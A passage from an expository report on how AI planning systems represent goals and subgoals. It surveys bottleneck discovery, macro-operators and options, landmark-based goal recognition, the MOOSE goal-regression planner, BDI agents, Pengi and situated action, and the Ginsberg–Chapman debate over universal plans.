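To avoid trivial results, the program ignores states near the beginning and end of each run, since these may appear in every successful run. It repeats its search after each run and keeps a running score *c* for each state. Whenever a state ranks first, the program replaces its score with $\lambda(c + 1)$, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the score of a state that always ranks first approaches 9. The program turns a state into a subgoal only if its score passes a threshold, so a state that ranks first once by chance has little effect.

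McGovern and Barto reported that creating subgoals in this way sped up learning on the original task and helped the agent with related tasks, including in a simulation of a mobile robot. They attributed the improvement partly to exploration, since an agent that moves at random tends to stay in one room, while one that can head for the doorway moves between rooms more easily. They warned that unhelpful subgoals can slow learning and that some tasks have no useful bottlenecks.

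### Repeated actions and reusable skills

A landmark or a bottleneck specifies what the robot should achieve but not how, whereas a macro-operator records a sequence of actions. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, added macro-operators to STRIPS. After STRIPS had solved a problem, the system replaced the names in the plan with parameters, so that a plan about one box could apply to others. STRIPS could then use all or part of the stored plan as a single action in a later problem.

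In the vault example, "Go to Closet, Take key, Return to Hall" would become "go to room *r*, take object *o*, return to the Hall". As a single action, it requires the robot to be in the Hall and the object to be in room *r*. It adds "has *o*" and deletes "*o* in *r*". The robot's movements aren't among the effects, because it finishes where it started. With this macro-operator, the five-action plan has three steps: fetch the key, unlock the door and enter the Vault.

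The macro-operators in Korf's Rubik's Cube program are sequences of moves that disturb some pieces and then restore them. They are patterns in plans, but none of them corresponds to a single fact that the program could treat as an intermediate condition.

A macro-operator always performs the same actions, even if one of them fails. If each action works 90% of the time, the three actions for fetching the key all work only about 73% of the time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a more flexible unit called an option. An option is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that an agent follows for a period of time while responding to what happens. Examples include picking up an object, going to lunch, travelling to a distant city and even twitching a muscle.

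Formally, an option is a triple ⟨*I*, π, β⟩. Here *I* is the set of states in which the agent can start the option, π is the policy, and β(*s*) is the probability of stopping in state *s*. An option for getting the key could work as follows:

- *I* contains states 1 and 2, in which the robot doesn't have the key.
- π chooses Go to Closet in state 1 and Take key in state 2.
- β is 1 in every state in which the robot has the key, and 0 otherwise.

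If the key slips from the robot's grip, the robot is still in state 2, so it tries again. If each action has a 90% chance of success, a robot starting in the Hall needs about 2.2 actions on average.

This option appears to have a goal, since it stops when the robot has the key, but the definition of an option doesn't require one. An option could have the robot walk back and forth between the Hall and the Closet, with a 10% chance of stopping after each move. It would have a beginning and an end but no intended outcome.

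McGovern and Barto do give their options a goal, which is to reach a bottleneck. When the program finds a bottleneck, it creates an option with a penalty of 1 for every step until the agent gets there, so the agent learns to get there quickly. The agent can start the option in any state that it visited shortly before the bottleneck in an earlier run. The program first finds the bottleneck as a regularity in the agent's past behaviour and then treats it as a target, so the two views of goals describe different stages of the same process.

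### Inferring a goal from part of a plan

An observer can use landmarks to work out which goal an unfinished plan is meant to reach. This task is called goal recognition, and *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) lists crime detection and care of the elderly among its uses. Some systems compare what they observe with a library of plans. This can be fast and accurate, but the library takes a lot of work to write. Pereira's landmark methods instead need a description of the available actions, and they don't have to run a planner while observing.

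Suppose a mop also hangs in the Closet, and an observer knows that the robot is trying either to get the mop or to enter the Vault. If we leave out facts that are true at the start, getting the mop has two landmarks ("in Closet" and "has mop"), and entering the Vault has four ("in Closet", "has key", "unlocked" and "in Vault"). The observer counts how many landmarks of each goal the robot has reached.

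| Latest action | Vault | Mop |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Closet | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Take key | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Return to Hall | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Unlock | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

If the observer picks the goal with the larger share, it guesses the mop at first, can't decide after the robot takes the key, and guesses the Vault only when the robot unlocks the door. This is slower than necessary, since taking the key is already good evidence for the Vault.

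The simple share favours goals with few landmarks and gives full weight to "in Closet", which both goals require. Pereira also uses a measure that weights each landmark by how unique it is. If the observer counts "in Closet" as half a landmark for each goal, then after the robot takes the key, the Vault has 1.5 out of 3.5, or 43%, and the mop has 0.5 out of 1.5, or 33%. With these weights, the observer guesses correctly two actions earlier.

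The observer's description of the actions may be incomplete. The observer might not know, for example, whether unlocking the door requires a key. Pereira adapts the landmark methods to allow for possible preconditions and effects. In his tests, the adapted methods were fast and accurate compared with the originals at most levels of incompleteness.

A correct guess is evidence about where the robot is going, but not about whether the robot represents "has key" as a subgoal. The observer also needs its own goal conditions, because it must have a list of possible goals before it can work out the landmarks of each.

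### Learning rules from solved problems

People can also write down the regularities they already know. *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013) describes planners that use hand-written methods for splitting goals into subgoals. To move a package between cities, for example, a planner should get it to an airport in the first city, then to an airport in the second, and then to its destination.

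A planner that depends entirely on such methods can fail if one is missing or wrong. Shivashankar and colleagues note that SHOP, an earlier planner that split tasks in a similar way, was disqualified from a planning competition in 2000 because its creators made an error in writing one set of problems. They therefore designed a planner that uses hand-written methods where it can and otherwise relies on landmarks and ordinary chaining of actions.

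*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOOSE, a system that instead learns its rules from examples. MOOSE is designed for generalised planning, in which a program learns to solve a whole family of problems from a few small ones.

1. It takes a training problem and puts the separate facts in its goal in some order.
2. It uses an ordinary planner to find the shortest plan for the first fact, then continues from the resulting state to the next fact, and so on.
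3. It regresses each fact backwards through the plan that achieved it.
4. At every step it makes a rule from the regressed conditions, the goal and the remaining actions, and replaces the names with variables.

By default, MOOSE tries up to three orders for each problem. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring a cake from the backyard to the kitchen, where there is also a dog. The last action is to put the cake down. Regressing through it produces the rule "if you are at location *l* holding object *o*, and the goal is to have *o* at *l*, put *o* down". Regressing one step further produces the rule "if you are holding *o* somewhere else, and the goal is to have *o* at *l*, go to *l* and then put *o* down". The dog appears in neither rule because the plan doesn't depend on it.

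To solve a new problem, MOOSE chooses an applicable rule with the fewest remaining actions, carries out all those actions, and repeats this until the whole goal is true.

The same method would turn the regression of the vault plan into five rules. "Battery charged" wouldn't appear in any of them unless some operator needed power, so regression removes this useless regularity without needing failed runs for comparison. It also drops the key from the last rule, which requires only that the robot is in the Hall and the door is unlocked. But the five rules don't cover state 7, where the robot is in the Closet and the door is unlocked, because the training plan never passed through that state. MOOSE would need another example to learn what to do there.

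Chen and colleagues tested MOOSE on problems far larger than those it was trained on. In the Ferry problems, for example, it was trained with at most two cars and tested with up to 974. Each planner had thirty minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The figures for MOOSE are averages over repeated training runs.

| Task | Problems | Solved by MOOSE | Solved by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
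| Find any plan | 720 | 719.6 | 558 (LAMA) |
| Find any plan, with numerical quantities | 360 | 360 | 262 |
| Find a shortest plan | 240 | about 183 | 154 (SymK) |

MOOSE had an advantage over LAMA, a general-purpose planner that wasn't trained on related problems. But the competing planner that did learn from examples solved only 283 of the 720 problems in its best configuration. Training MOOSE took less than ten minutes for each kind of classical problem. To find shortest plans, MOOSE used its rules to limit the choices available to SymK. This doesn't guarantee the shortest plan in practice, although the plans it found in the tests were optimal.

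The number of rules shows how much regularity each kind of problem contains. MOOSE learned four rules for Gripper, a task about moving balls, and 167 for Barman, a task about mixing drinks. Regressing two goals together instead of one increased the Gripper rules from four to ten and shortened the plans by 25%. The same change for Rovers, a task about planetary exploration, increased the rules from 88 to 2,450 and shortened the plans by about 6%.

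Chen and colleagues chose problems that are easy to solve but hard to solve with the fewest actions, so the results don't show that MOOSE would do as well on every kind of problem. They also ran a broader test of its main assumption, that a planner can achieve the parts of a goal one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier ones. On problems from past planning competitions, achieving the parts this way gave a valid plan in 590 of the 1,184 cases in which the test finished. It worked on all 58 logistics problems for which the test finished and on none of the 35 blocks problems, as one would expect from the Sussman anomaly.

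A blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* presents MOOSE as a revival of two of that paper's ideas, regression and replacing names with variables. MOOSE's success is also a success for methods that begin with explicit goals, because every training problem has a goal condition, an ordinary planner searches for a way to satisfy it, and regression starts from it. After training, MOOSE uses a rule only if the rule's goal matches some part of the current problem's goal that isn't yet true.

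The results show that a system can have an explicit final goal without most intermediate targets. When MOOSE's robot is holding the cake in the backyard, it matches its situation to a rule, moves to the kitchen and puts the cake down, without adopting "be in the kitchen" as a subgoal and searching for a way to achieve it. During training, regression derived "be in the kitchen holding the cake" as a condition that had to hold before the last action. In the finished program, that condition is only the "if" part of a rule, which the robot checks but never tries to make true.

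## Goals without search: stored procedures and improvised action

MOOSE still needs an explicit final goal to choose a rule, but some systems do not. In one group, a goal is a signal that starts a stored procedure. In another, the agent has no plan and decides what to do at each moment. Neither group searches towards a target, so either can easily be mistaken for the regularity view.

### Goals that trigger procedures

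Programmers use agent languages to build software that must act promptly while the world changes. Many of these languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent by what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. The programmer writes a library of plans, each specifying the event that triggers it, the conditions under which it is suitable, and the steps to take. In the vault example, the event "get into the Vault" might trigger the usual five actions. The agent responds quickly because it only has to look up a plan, much as a planner with macro-operators reuses a stored sequence.

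In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues call this the procedural view of goals. BDI systems treat a goal as an event that triggers plans, and the language 3APL defines a goal as a procedure. On the declarative view, a goal is a description of the state the agent seeks, called a goal condition in this report.

Their example of what goes wrong without the description is a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. If someone moves the food while the cat is on its way, the cat makes both jumps and lands on an empty table. The procedure has finished, but the goal is unmet. An agent whose goal was only to run the procedure would count this as a success.

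Suppose the person instead moves the chair while the cat is on it. The cat can no longer reach the table, so it makes a new plan to get there by way of a shelf. It finds food on the shelf. The cat has now met its goal before finishing the procedure, but an agent that only followed procedures would leave the food and continue to the table. The moved chair also shows that a plan can fail without the goal becoming impossible.

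Winikoff and colleagues nevertheless want to keep the procedures, because an agent in a fast-changing environment may not have time to work out a plan. An agent that holds only descriptions might also adopt a goal it can do nothing about, such as making the rain stop. Attaching a procedure to the goal ensures that the agent has something to try. They therefore propose a construct that combines a description with procedures, Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), where *s* is the condition for success, *P* is a set of stored plans and *f* is the condition for giving up.

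1. If *s* or *f* is already true, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise it picks a suitable plan from *P* and starts it.
3. If *s* or *f* becomes true along the way, it abandons the rest of the plan.
4. If the plan ends and neither is true, it tries again from wherever it now is.

A robot with the goal "have the key" would stop walking to the Closet if a guard handed it the key in the Hall. But the robot can keep applying the last rule forever. If someone has taken the key home, and *f* covers only a broken key, the robot will keep going back to an empty hook. Working out whether a goal has become impossible is the plan-existence problem again, so in practice *f* will often be only a rough test for impossibility.

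The construct also misses some opportunities. It detects food on the shelf because the cat is standing next to the food, which makes *s* true. But if a robot passes a pen on a desk while going to the kitchen for one, "have a pen" is still false, so the robot keeps going to the kitchen unless one of its stored plans covers pens on desks.

The agent uses *s* to decide when to stop but doesn't search for actions that would bring *s* about, which is half of what the target view describes. Declared conditions also let the agent compare its goals. Winikoff and colleagues define a goal's necessary subgoals as those that come up whichever stored plan the agent chooses. The agent pools the subgoals of every step in a sequence, but keeps only the subgoals that alternative plans share. For example, a trip to the beach and a trip to the garage may each require the driver to buy petrol, in which case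 one stop can serve both.

A landmark must occur in every plan that solves the problem. A necessary subgoal is similar, but it only has to occur in every plan that somebody has written and stored. If the Vault has an open window that no stored plan uses, "have the key" can be a necessary subgoal without being a landmark.

### Plans as programs and plans as communication

Even a purely procedural BDI agent runs plans, but in *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) questioned whether people use plans this way.

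Agre and Chapman had four objections to what they call the plan-as-program view, that using a plan is like executing a computer program. In this view, a planner works out the steps, and a separate executive performs them mechanically, checks only the conditions the planner specified, and hands control back if it gets into trouble.

- Constructing such plans takes too much computation, for the kind of reason that the complexity results give.
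- The world changes unpredictably. A closed kitchen door may violate a precondition that the executive checks, but nothing tells it to look out for a pen on a desk nearby.
- An executive with no sense of its own needs every detail spelled out, and no planner could supply them all for a realistic task.
- The executive has to connect the words of the plan to things in front of it. An instruction to put A on B is easy to follow if every block has a bar code, but it is often hard to tell which suitcase at an airport is the right one.

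Their alternative is the plan-as-communication view, on which using a plan is like following someone's directions. The agent uses the plan as one resource among others, such as its surroundings, a scratch pad or a string around the finger, and keeps deciding for itself what to do.

Agre tried this with the route from his flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The directions were to go left out of the door to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. They left out that Essex Street had no sign near that corner, that getting to the hill meant a short detour to the right around a fence, and that a parking lot on the way didn't count as the first right. Three people who didn't know the area all found the station, though the missing sign bothered them.

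Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing cooperative arcade games. When one player called "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left immediately. A mechanical executive that turned at once might have walked into a wall because the doorway was still ahead, or been shot in the back by a monster behind a door on the right. When there was such a monster, the player turned right, killed it, and then went left, and both players regarded the instruction as obeyed.

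These observations are good evidence that a short plan can guide a long and varied course of action when its user is sensible. They are weaker evidence of how the user fills the gaps. The walkers may have worked backwards a good deal at the fence. In both cases, one person was also instructing another. Agre and Chapman hypothesized that people use their own plans in much the same way, but they called their ideas starting points.

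### How Pengi plays without a plan

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program designed to show how an agent could act sensibly without a plan. The program plays Pengo, a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until something stops it.

Pengi has a visual system, a simple motor system, and a central network of logic gates between them. In one example, no ice cube is in line with the bee. If the penguin goes to the left of one cube and kicks it, the cube will slide right, hit a second cube and stop in line with the bee. The penguin can then go around to the top of the first cube and kick it at the bee. A planner would turn this into a four-step plan, and its executive would then have to keep checking that the bee hadn't moved and that no other bee had disturbed the ice. Pengi instead looks for particular arrangements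 on the screen and responds to whichever one it finds.

- If a cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is in between, it kicks the cube.
- If such a cube is near but not adjacent, it moves the penguin towards it.
- If no cube is in line but it sees the two-cube arrangement, it goes to the first cube in order to kick it at the second.

These responses can produce the same four actions. The executive would take the last one because it had reached step four, while Pengi takes it because the cube is now in line with the bee. Pengi doesn't need a record of why the cube is there. If the bee wanders off after the first kick, Pengi responds to the new arrangement, with no plan to repair.

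The network can be small partly because of how Pengi represents things. A planner might call two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and have to track which is which. Pengi represents "the bee I am chasing", which can be one bee now and another later, so the same gates work for every bee. Similarly, a robot that represented "the key I can use on this door" would treat the Closet key and the spare key alike without anyone defining a category for both.

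Agre and Chapman reported that Pengi played "a pretty decent game". It dropped one pattern of play when something went wrong, took up another when an opportunity arose, and combined patterns in useful ways they hadn't anticipated. It also did silly things in situations they hadn't wired it for. They described its activity as directed towards goals such as killing certain bees, although the program, as they describe it, contains no description of a dead bee that it tries to satisfy. This leaves open whether a system can have a goal only if such a description is among the causes of its behaviour. They also thought that a harder version of the game might require Pengi to consult a plan, probably in something like natural language.

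### Suchman on plans and situated action

Agre and Chapman credited Lucy Suchman with introducing them to the sociology behind some of these ideas. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) argued that plans derive from situated action, meaning action that depends in essential ways on its circumstances. People improvise as they act. They may project what they will do beforehand and describe it afterwards as though it had followed a plan, but in her view neither account determines the action. They reason deliberately about means and ends mainly when something breaks down or is unfamiliar.

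Suchman began with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two ways of sailing. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A Trukese navigator, in the western Pacific, sets off for an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course.

The navigator is a good example of purposeful action without a plan, but he still has a target, because he chose his island before he left. Someone who holds the target view could say that he is continually reducing the difference between where he is and where he wants to be. Elsewhere in the work, Suchman made the stronger claim that people often don't know in advance what they want to bring about. They come across an outcome they like and only then identify it as what they were aiming at "all along". If that is right, some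 goals are descriptions people give their actions afterwards, and neither the target view nor the regularity view fits them well. Her claim seems much more true of an afternoon's wandering than of fetching a key.

Her own evidence came from people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers had assumed that people's actions reflect an underlying plan. She found that its insensitivity to users' particular circumstances fundamentally limited the machine. This is evidence against building a help system on guesses about users' plans, but it doesn't show that the users had no plans or that their plans didn't affect what they did.

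### Ginsberg's counting argument

The vault robot could also act without planning if someone gave it a table of responses. In state 1 it goes to the Closet, in state 2 it takes the key, in states 3 and 7 it returns to the Hall, in state 4 it unlocks the door, and in state 5 it enters the Vault. Marcel Schoppers coined the term "universal plan" for this kind of table. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. He classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes gives the wrong action.

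Ginsberg's objection was that such tables get too big. Suppose an agent has *n* sensors, each of which is on or off, and every combination of readings is possible. There are then 2ⁿ situations. If the agent has *a* possible actions and can take any combination of them, the number of different universal plans is

$$(2^a)^{2^n}.$$

The number of circuits with *g* gates, on the other hand, is at most

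$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a},$$

because each gate is one of 16 types, and each input and each action has to be connected to some gate or sensor. Small circuits are far too few to go round, so most universal plans need large ones. For 20 sensors and a single decision about whether to act, setting the two numbers equal gives about 31,000 gates. For 30 sensors it gives about 20 million.

He added examples in which he thought a good response would depend on many details. Schoppers had imagined a baby who keeps knocking over the blocks that a robot is stacking. A person in the robot's place might carry two blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and might consider whose baby it was. Another example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations.

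Ginsberg conceded that it was practical to prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and that an approximate universal plan was suitable for a video game. But he objected that an agent limited to stored responses can't do better by thinking for longer.

### Chapman's reply

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the count applies to any computation. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and he expected activity to have structure too. In the vault, for example, the seven facts would give 128 situations if they were independent, but the robot can reach only seven.

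He also pointed out that Pengi's visual system has a memory, so Pengi can act differently on two occasions when its sensors give the same readings. Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan rules this out.

Chapman also wrote a program, Blockhead, to do the fruitcake task. Its central system has 152 gates, and it can move a few visual markers around the scene. Blockhead copies any stack of blocks it is given as a model.

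1. It puts a marker on a block, moves the marker down to the table, and then jumps it to the right until it reaches the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the model.
2. It finds another block with the same letter.
3. It moves a marker to the top of whatever is on that block and puts the blocks above it on the table, one at a time.
4. It puts the block it wanted onto the copy, moves the first marker up to the next letter of the model, and repeats the process until there are no more letters.

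Chapman showed Blockhead working on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, ways. The number of arrangements doesn't matter, because Blockhead never represents most of the scene. For example, it clears a block the same way whichever blocks are on top.

This refutes the claim that the fruitcake task needs an enormous circuit, but the count of 152 gates makes the result look broader than it is. The count excludes the visual system, which finds blocks on request and, in the program, reads the block data directly instead of processing an image. Chapman had also worked out the method himself, and he wired the circuit to build from the bottom up, the order that avoids the Sussman anomaly. He acknowledged that Pengi was specific to its game, didn't improve with practice and couldn't detect some kinds of novelty, though he thought learning might fix all three. He also accepted that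 many tasks require people to make plans.

### What each argument establishes

Ginsberg proved that most functions from situations to actions are too big to store. But agents don't need most of these functions, and he didn't prove that the ones they need are too big. Chapman showed that one task has a small solution, but one example can't show that everyday activities generally have one.

Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* gives a more relevant proof. It shows that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some planning domains and goals have no universal plan that is small, gives its answer quickly, and always reaches the goal when that is possible. The hierarchy is a series of problem classes that starts with the easy problems and those whose solutions are easy to check. It would collapse if its upper levels were no harder than its lower ones, which few theorists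 expect. The result holds even when no action deletes anything and each action has at most two preconditions. Adding a small memory wouldn't help, because plans in the proof's domains are short enough for a fast program to simulate from beginning to end.

The problem disappears if either the space limit or the time limit is removed. A huge table can give the right answer quickly, and a small program can give it slowly by planning from the current state, taking the first action, and planning again. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, had similarly described the choice as a trade of space for time, rejecting both extremes but favouring the use of more space.

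Planning again at every step can trap the robot in a loop, even when every plan is correct. Jonsson and Backstrom illustrated this with a small example, and something similar can happen with the vault. Suppose that in state 5, with the door unlocked, the planner returns the valid but roundabout plan "Go to Closet, Return to Hall, Enter Vault". The robot goes to the Closet and plans again, and the new plan is "Return to Hall, Enter Vault". It returns to the Hall, is back in state 5, and gets the first plan again, so it never enters the Vault. This can't happen if the planner always finds a shortest plan.

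However, Jonsson and Backstrom cite a proof by Selman that, under the same assumption about the hierarchy, no small universal plan can always produce the shortest plans, even for stacking blocks. Blockhead is consistent with this because Chapman claimed only that it acts correctly, not that it uses the fewest moves.

Ginsberg was therefore right that stored responses can't replace thinking in every domain, but we can infer little from this about any particular domain, as Chapman rightly argued. The theorem isn't an argument for planners either, since no planner can be small, fast and complete in all these domains. By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished systems that specify an action for every situation from those that store responses for only some, and thought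 Chapman's reply accepted the distinction.

### Where the regularity lies

On the regularity view, "have the key" is a subgoal because of a pattern in the successful plans themselves, including plans nobody has written down or carried out. In a BDI system, a programmer writes the pattern into the plan library, perhaps after noticing what successful plans have in common, and can get it wrong.

Agre and Chapman looked for regularities in the interaction between simple machinery and its environment. Pengi tends to line up a cube before a kill, and this depends on its gates, how ice slides and what the bees do. Agre and Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, extended the idea to the conventions and stable conditions that agents themselves maintain. A robot can always look for the key in the Closet if everyone who borrows it puts it back there.

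Suppose someone replaces the lock on the Vault with a keypad and writes the code on the wall of the Hall. "Have the key" is then no longer common to all successful plans, whether or not the robot knows about the change. A BDI robot's library still contains the old procedure, so the robot fetches the key and fails at the door. An improvising robot's gates are also unchanged, so it fetches the key too, but the pattern that used to end in the Vault no longer occurs.

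## Which comes first, the goal or the plan

A robot that plans from a list of operators would also fetch the key if nobody had told it about the keypad. On the target view, "have the key" is still one of its subgoals, though a useless one. On the regularity view, it has stopped being a subgoal, because the key no longer helps anyone get into the Vault.

The verdicts differ because the two views explain goals and plans in opposite orders. On the target view, the goal comes first and a plan is whatever satisfies it, whereas on the regularity view, the plans that work come first and a goal is something they have in common.

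The five objections below all claim that the regularity view gets this order wrong. The objections and replies were devised for this comparison, except where a source is named.

### Circularity

The regularity view seems to define goals in terms of goals.

1. On the regularity view, a goal is a pattern in plans that reliably lead to desired states.
2. Nobody can pick out those plans without knowing which states are desired.
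3. A state that an agent desires to bring about by its own action is already a goal.
4. So the regularity view needs the idea of a goal in order to say what a goal is.

The best reply is to apply the view only to subgoals. We can define subgoals in terms of final goals without circularity if we define final goals some other way, just as we can define "ancestor" in terms of "parent" if we define "parent" separately. Yudkowsky does this when he takes the supergoal as given. The reply works, but the regularity view then does not explain why being in the Vault is the robot's goal.

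A bolder reply is that we can find final goals in behaviour too. Whichever of the six states outside the Vault the robot starts in, it ends up in the Vault and stops there. We can observe this without knowing what the robot desires, and call the Vault its final goal. But a ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and few people would say the ball has a goal. On this account, a robot that tried to enter the Vault but always failed would not have the Vault as its final goal.

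### Novelty

People adopt goals that nobody has ever reached.

1. If a goal is a pattern in successful plans, there must be successful plans for it to be a pattern in.
2. In 1961, when President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, nobody had carried out a successful plan for doing so.
3. Landing a man on the Moon was already a goal.
4. So that goal was not a pattern in successful plans.

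The argument confuses plans that would succeed with plans that somebody has carried out. The vault problem has infinitely many successful plans, and the planner that Hoffmann and colleagues built can find landmarks before it has found any of them. Plans for reaching the Moon existed in 1961 in the same sense, and they had features in common, such as slowing down before touching the ground. The argument does count against McGovern and Barto's program, which needs at least one successful run.

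People can't survey every possible plan, so they also need a way to imagine new ones. *Hierarchical planning*, a forum post about "context agents", describes how an agent could build a plan out of familiar parts. A context is a simplified model of part of the world, with its own states and actions.

1. It makes a rough plan in its starting context, such as "go to the store, then come home".
2. It selects the first action in the plan.
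3. If it can perform that action directly, as it can tense a muscle, it does so and returns to the starting context.
4. If it can't, the action becomes the goal in a more detailed context, and the agent plans again there.

"Go to the store" is therefore an action in one plan and the goal of the next. The contexts don't have to run strictly from general to specific. If a cyclist's light fails on the way to the store, the cyclist may decide to buy batteries, which leads back to "go to the store" for a different purpose.

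When a reader suggested that this design discouraged creative thinking, one reply was that new ideas could come from combining contexts. A Moon landing could be such a combination. In 1961, engineers already knew something about launching rockets, steering them and slowing them down, but nobody had combined these steps to take a person to the Moon.

In a context agent, every subgoal starts out as a step in a rougher plan, so the plan comes before the subgoal. Only the top-level goal comes before any plan, because the agent needs a measure of success before it can plan. Subgoals still aren't regularities in plans, because the agent adopts a subgoal such as "go to the store" as the next step of one plan, whether or not other successful plans contain it.

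The appeal to familiar concepts also partly supports the target view. Before NASA chose its method for reaching the Moon in 1962, people had put together a description of the outcome, a person on the Moon, without settling on a plan. On the target view, a goal is a description that guides the search for a plan. Patterns in possible plans explain why it was worth working on a way to slow down, but they don't explain how Kennedy could have the final goal.

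### Irrelevant regularities

Successful plans also share features that nobody would call subgoals.

1. Whenever a person succeeds in fetching a key, they breathe along the way.
2. If every pattern shared by successful plans is a subgoal, breathing is a subgoal of fetching a key.
3. People who fetch keys don't normally pursue breathing as a subgoal.
4. So some shared patterns are not subgoals.

An obvious reply is to count a pattern only if the plan would fail without it, but this doesn't exclude breathing. Someone who stopped breathing for a ten-minute errand would collapse before finishing it, so breathing passes the test just as having the key does. The test does exclude the colour of the walls, since the plan would still work if someone repainted them.

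The regularity view must also require that the condition wouldn't hold unless the agent did something about it. Breathing isn't a subgoal on an ordinary errand, because it happens on its own, but it becomes one in a corridor full of smoke, where the person has to act to get air. Similarly, keeping the robot's battery charged becomes a subgoal only when the battery is likely to run out. These classifications seem right. STRIPS would produce them too if its operators listed air and power as preconditions, because it makes a subgoal only out of a precondition that isn't yet true.

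By-products are a harder case. When the robot takes the key, it leaves an empty hook in the Closet. Every successful plan empties the hook, and the hook wouldn't be empty if the robot had done nothing. If the hook weren't empty, the key would still be hanging there and the plan would fail. So the empty hook passes both tests, but it isn't a subgoal.

To rule out the empty hook as the cause of success, we have to change one thing at a time. If we hang a copy of the key on the hook and let the robot keep the original, the plan still works. If we leave the hook empty but take the key from the robot, the plan fails. This tests what causes success, in line with Yudkowsky's point that planning depends on causes and not just on reliable signs.

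With this causal test added, the regularity view picks out nearly the same conditions as goal regression. Regression derives these conditions from the operators' preconditions, while the causal test depends on what would happen if a condition were different. The two methods can give different results when the operators are wrong, as they are after someone installs the keypad.

### Impossible goals

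For more than two thousand years, people tried to square the circle. They wanted to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge in a finite number of steps. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a fact about π that makes this impossible.

1. Squaring the circle was a goal for the people who attempted it.
2. No plan for squaring the circle succeeds.
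3. A pattern in successful plans requires at least one successful plan.
4. So squaring the circle was not a pattern in successful plans.

The formal definition of a landmark makes this worse, because every fact counts as a landmark when a problem has no solution. Burning the paper would then qualify as a subgoal just as much as drawing a line.

A defender of the regularity view can reply that the pattern is found across plans that people expected to work. For example, anyone who could construct a straight line as long as the circle's circumference could square the circle by well-known steps. Constructing that line was therefore a sensible subgoal, although it is also impossible. Similarly, "have the key" is still a subgoal for the robot that doesn't know about the keypad, because every plan it expects to work includes getting the key.

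But this reply moves the theory much closer to the target view. The patterns now depend on what the agent believes about its plans, and the agent can't believe that a plan will produce a square of the right area unless it can represent that outcome.

Impossible goals also cause a problem for any version of the target view that identifies a goal with the set of states that satisfy it. Doubling the cube, or constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one, is also impossible with a compass and straightedge. No state satisfies either goal, so both correspond to the empty set, even though they are different goals. To tell them apart, the target view has to refer to how the agent represents them, which Abel and Ho call the form of a goal.

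Someone who suspects that a goal is impossible can switch to the goal of proving it. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) discusses a puzzle in which the solver removes two opposite corners from a checkerboard and tries to cover the rest with dominoes. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, one black and one white. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain but only 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover them all.

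The proof is easy for someone who thinks of counting colours but seems hopeless to someone who considers every arrangement of dominoes. Newell said nobody had found a reasonable way to get a program to look for the better representation. Counting the colours is part of a successful plan for the proof, but nobody can find that step by working backwards from a covered board.

### Subgoals needed only once

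In April 1970, after an explosion on the Apollo 13 spacecraft, its crew moved into the lunar module. The module didn't have enough filters to remove the carbon dioxide that three men would breathe out on the way home. The command module had spare filters, but they were square and the lunar module's were round. Engineers on the ground designed an adapter, which the crew built out of plastic bags, cardboard and tape.

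1. A regularity is something that recurs.
2. Making the square filters work in the lunar module was a subgoal that came up once.
3. So some subgoals are not regularities.

A defender of the regularity view can answer that a pattern may recur across possible plans even if it never recurs in history. The crew could have built the adapter in several ways, most of which would have led to breathable air and a chance of getting home. Yudkowsky's definition of a subgoal requires only this recurrence across possible plans.

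A problem with only one possible plan would be harder for the view. Every condition in the plan would be common to all successful plans simply because there was only one. The causal test could still separate the subgoals from the by-products, but it would no longer test for a regularity in any ordinary sense.

The reply also doesn't explain how the engineers thought of the adapter. They couldn't have found the subgoal by comparing earlier missions, since no earlier crew had needed an adapter. They presumably began with the difference between the filters they had and the ones they needed, much as the General Problem Solver would.

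### Do the two views describe different levels?

Several of these replies turn the regularity view into a claim about the problem the planner faces, regardless of what happens inside it. This suggests the two views may not conflict. The following argument is also a construction, but it draws on work by Marr, Newell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

1. The same system can have several correct descriptions at different levels.
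2. The target view specifies what counts as success.
3. The regularity view explains why pursuing certain intermediate conditions helps.
4. Both of these claims can be true of the same system.
5. So the two views don't conflict.

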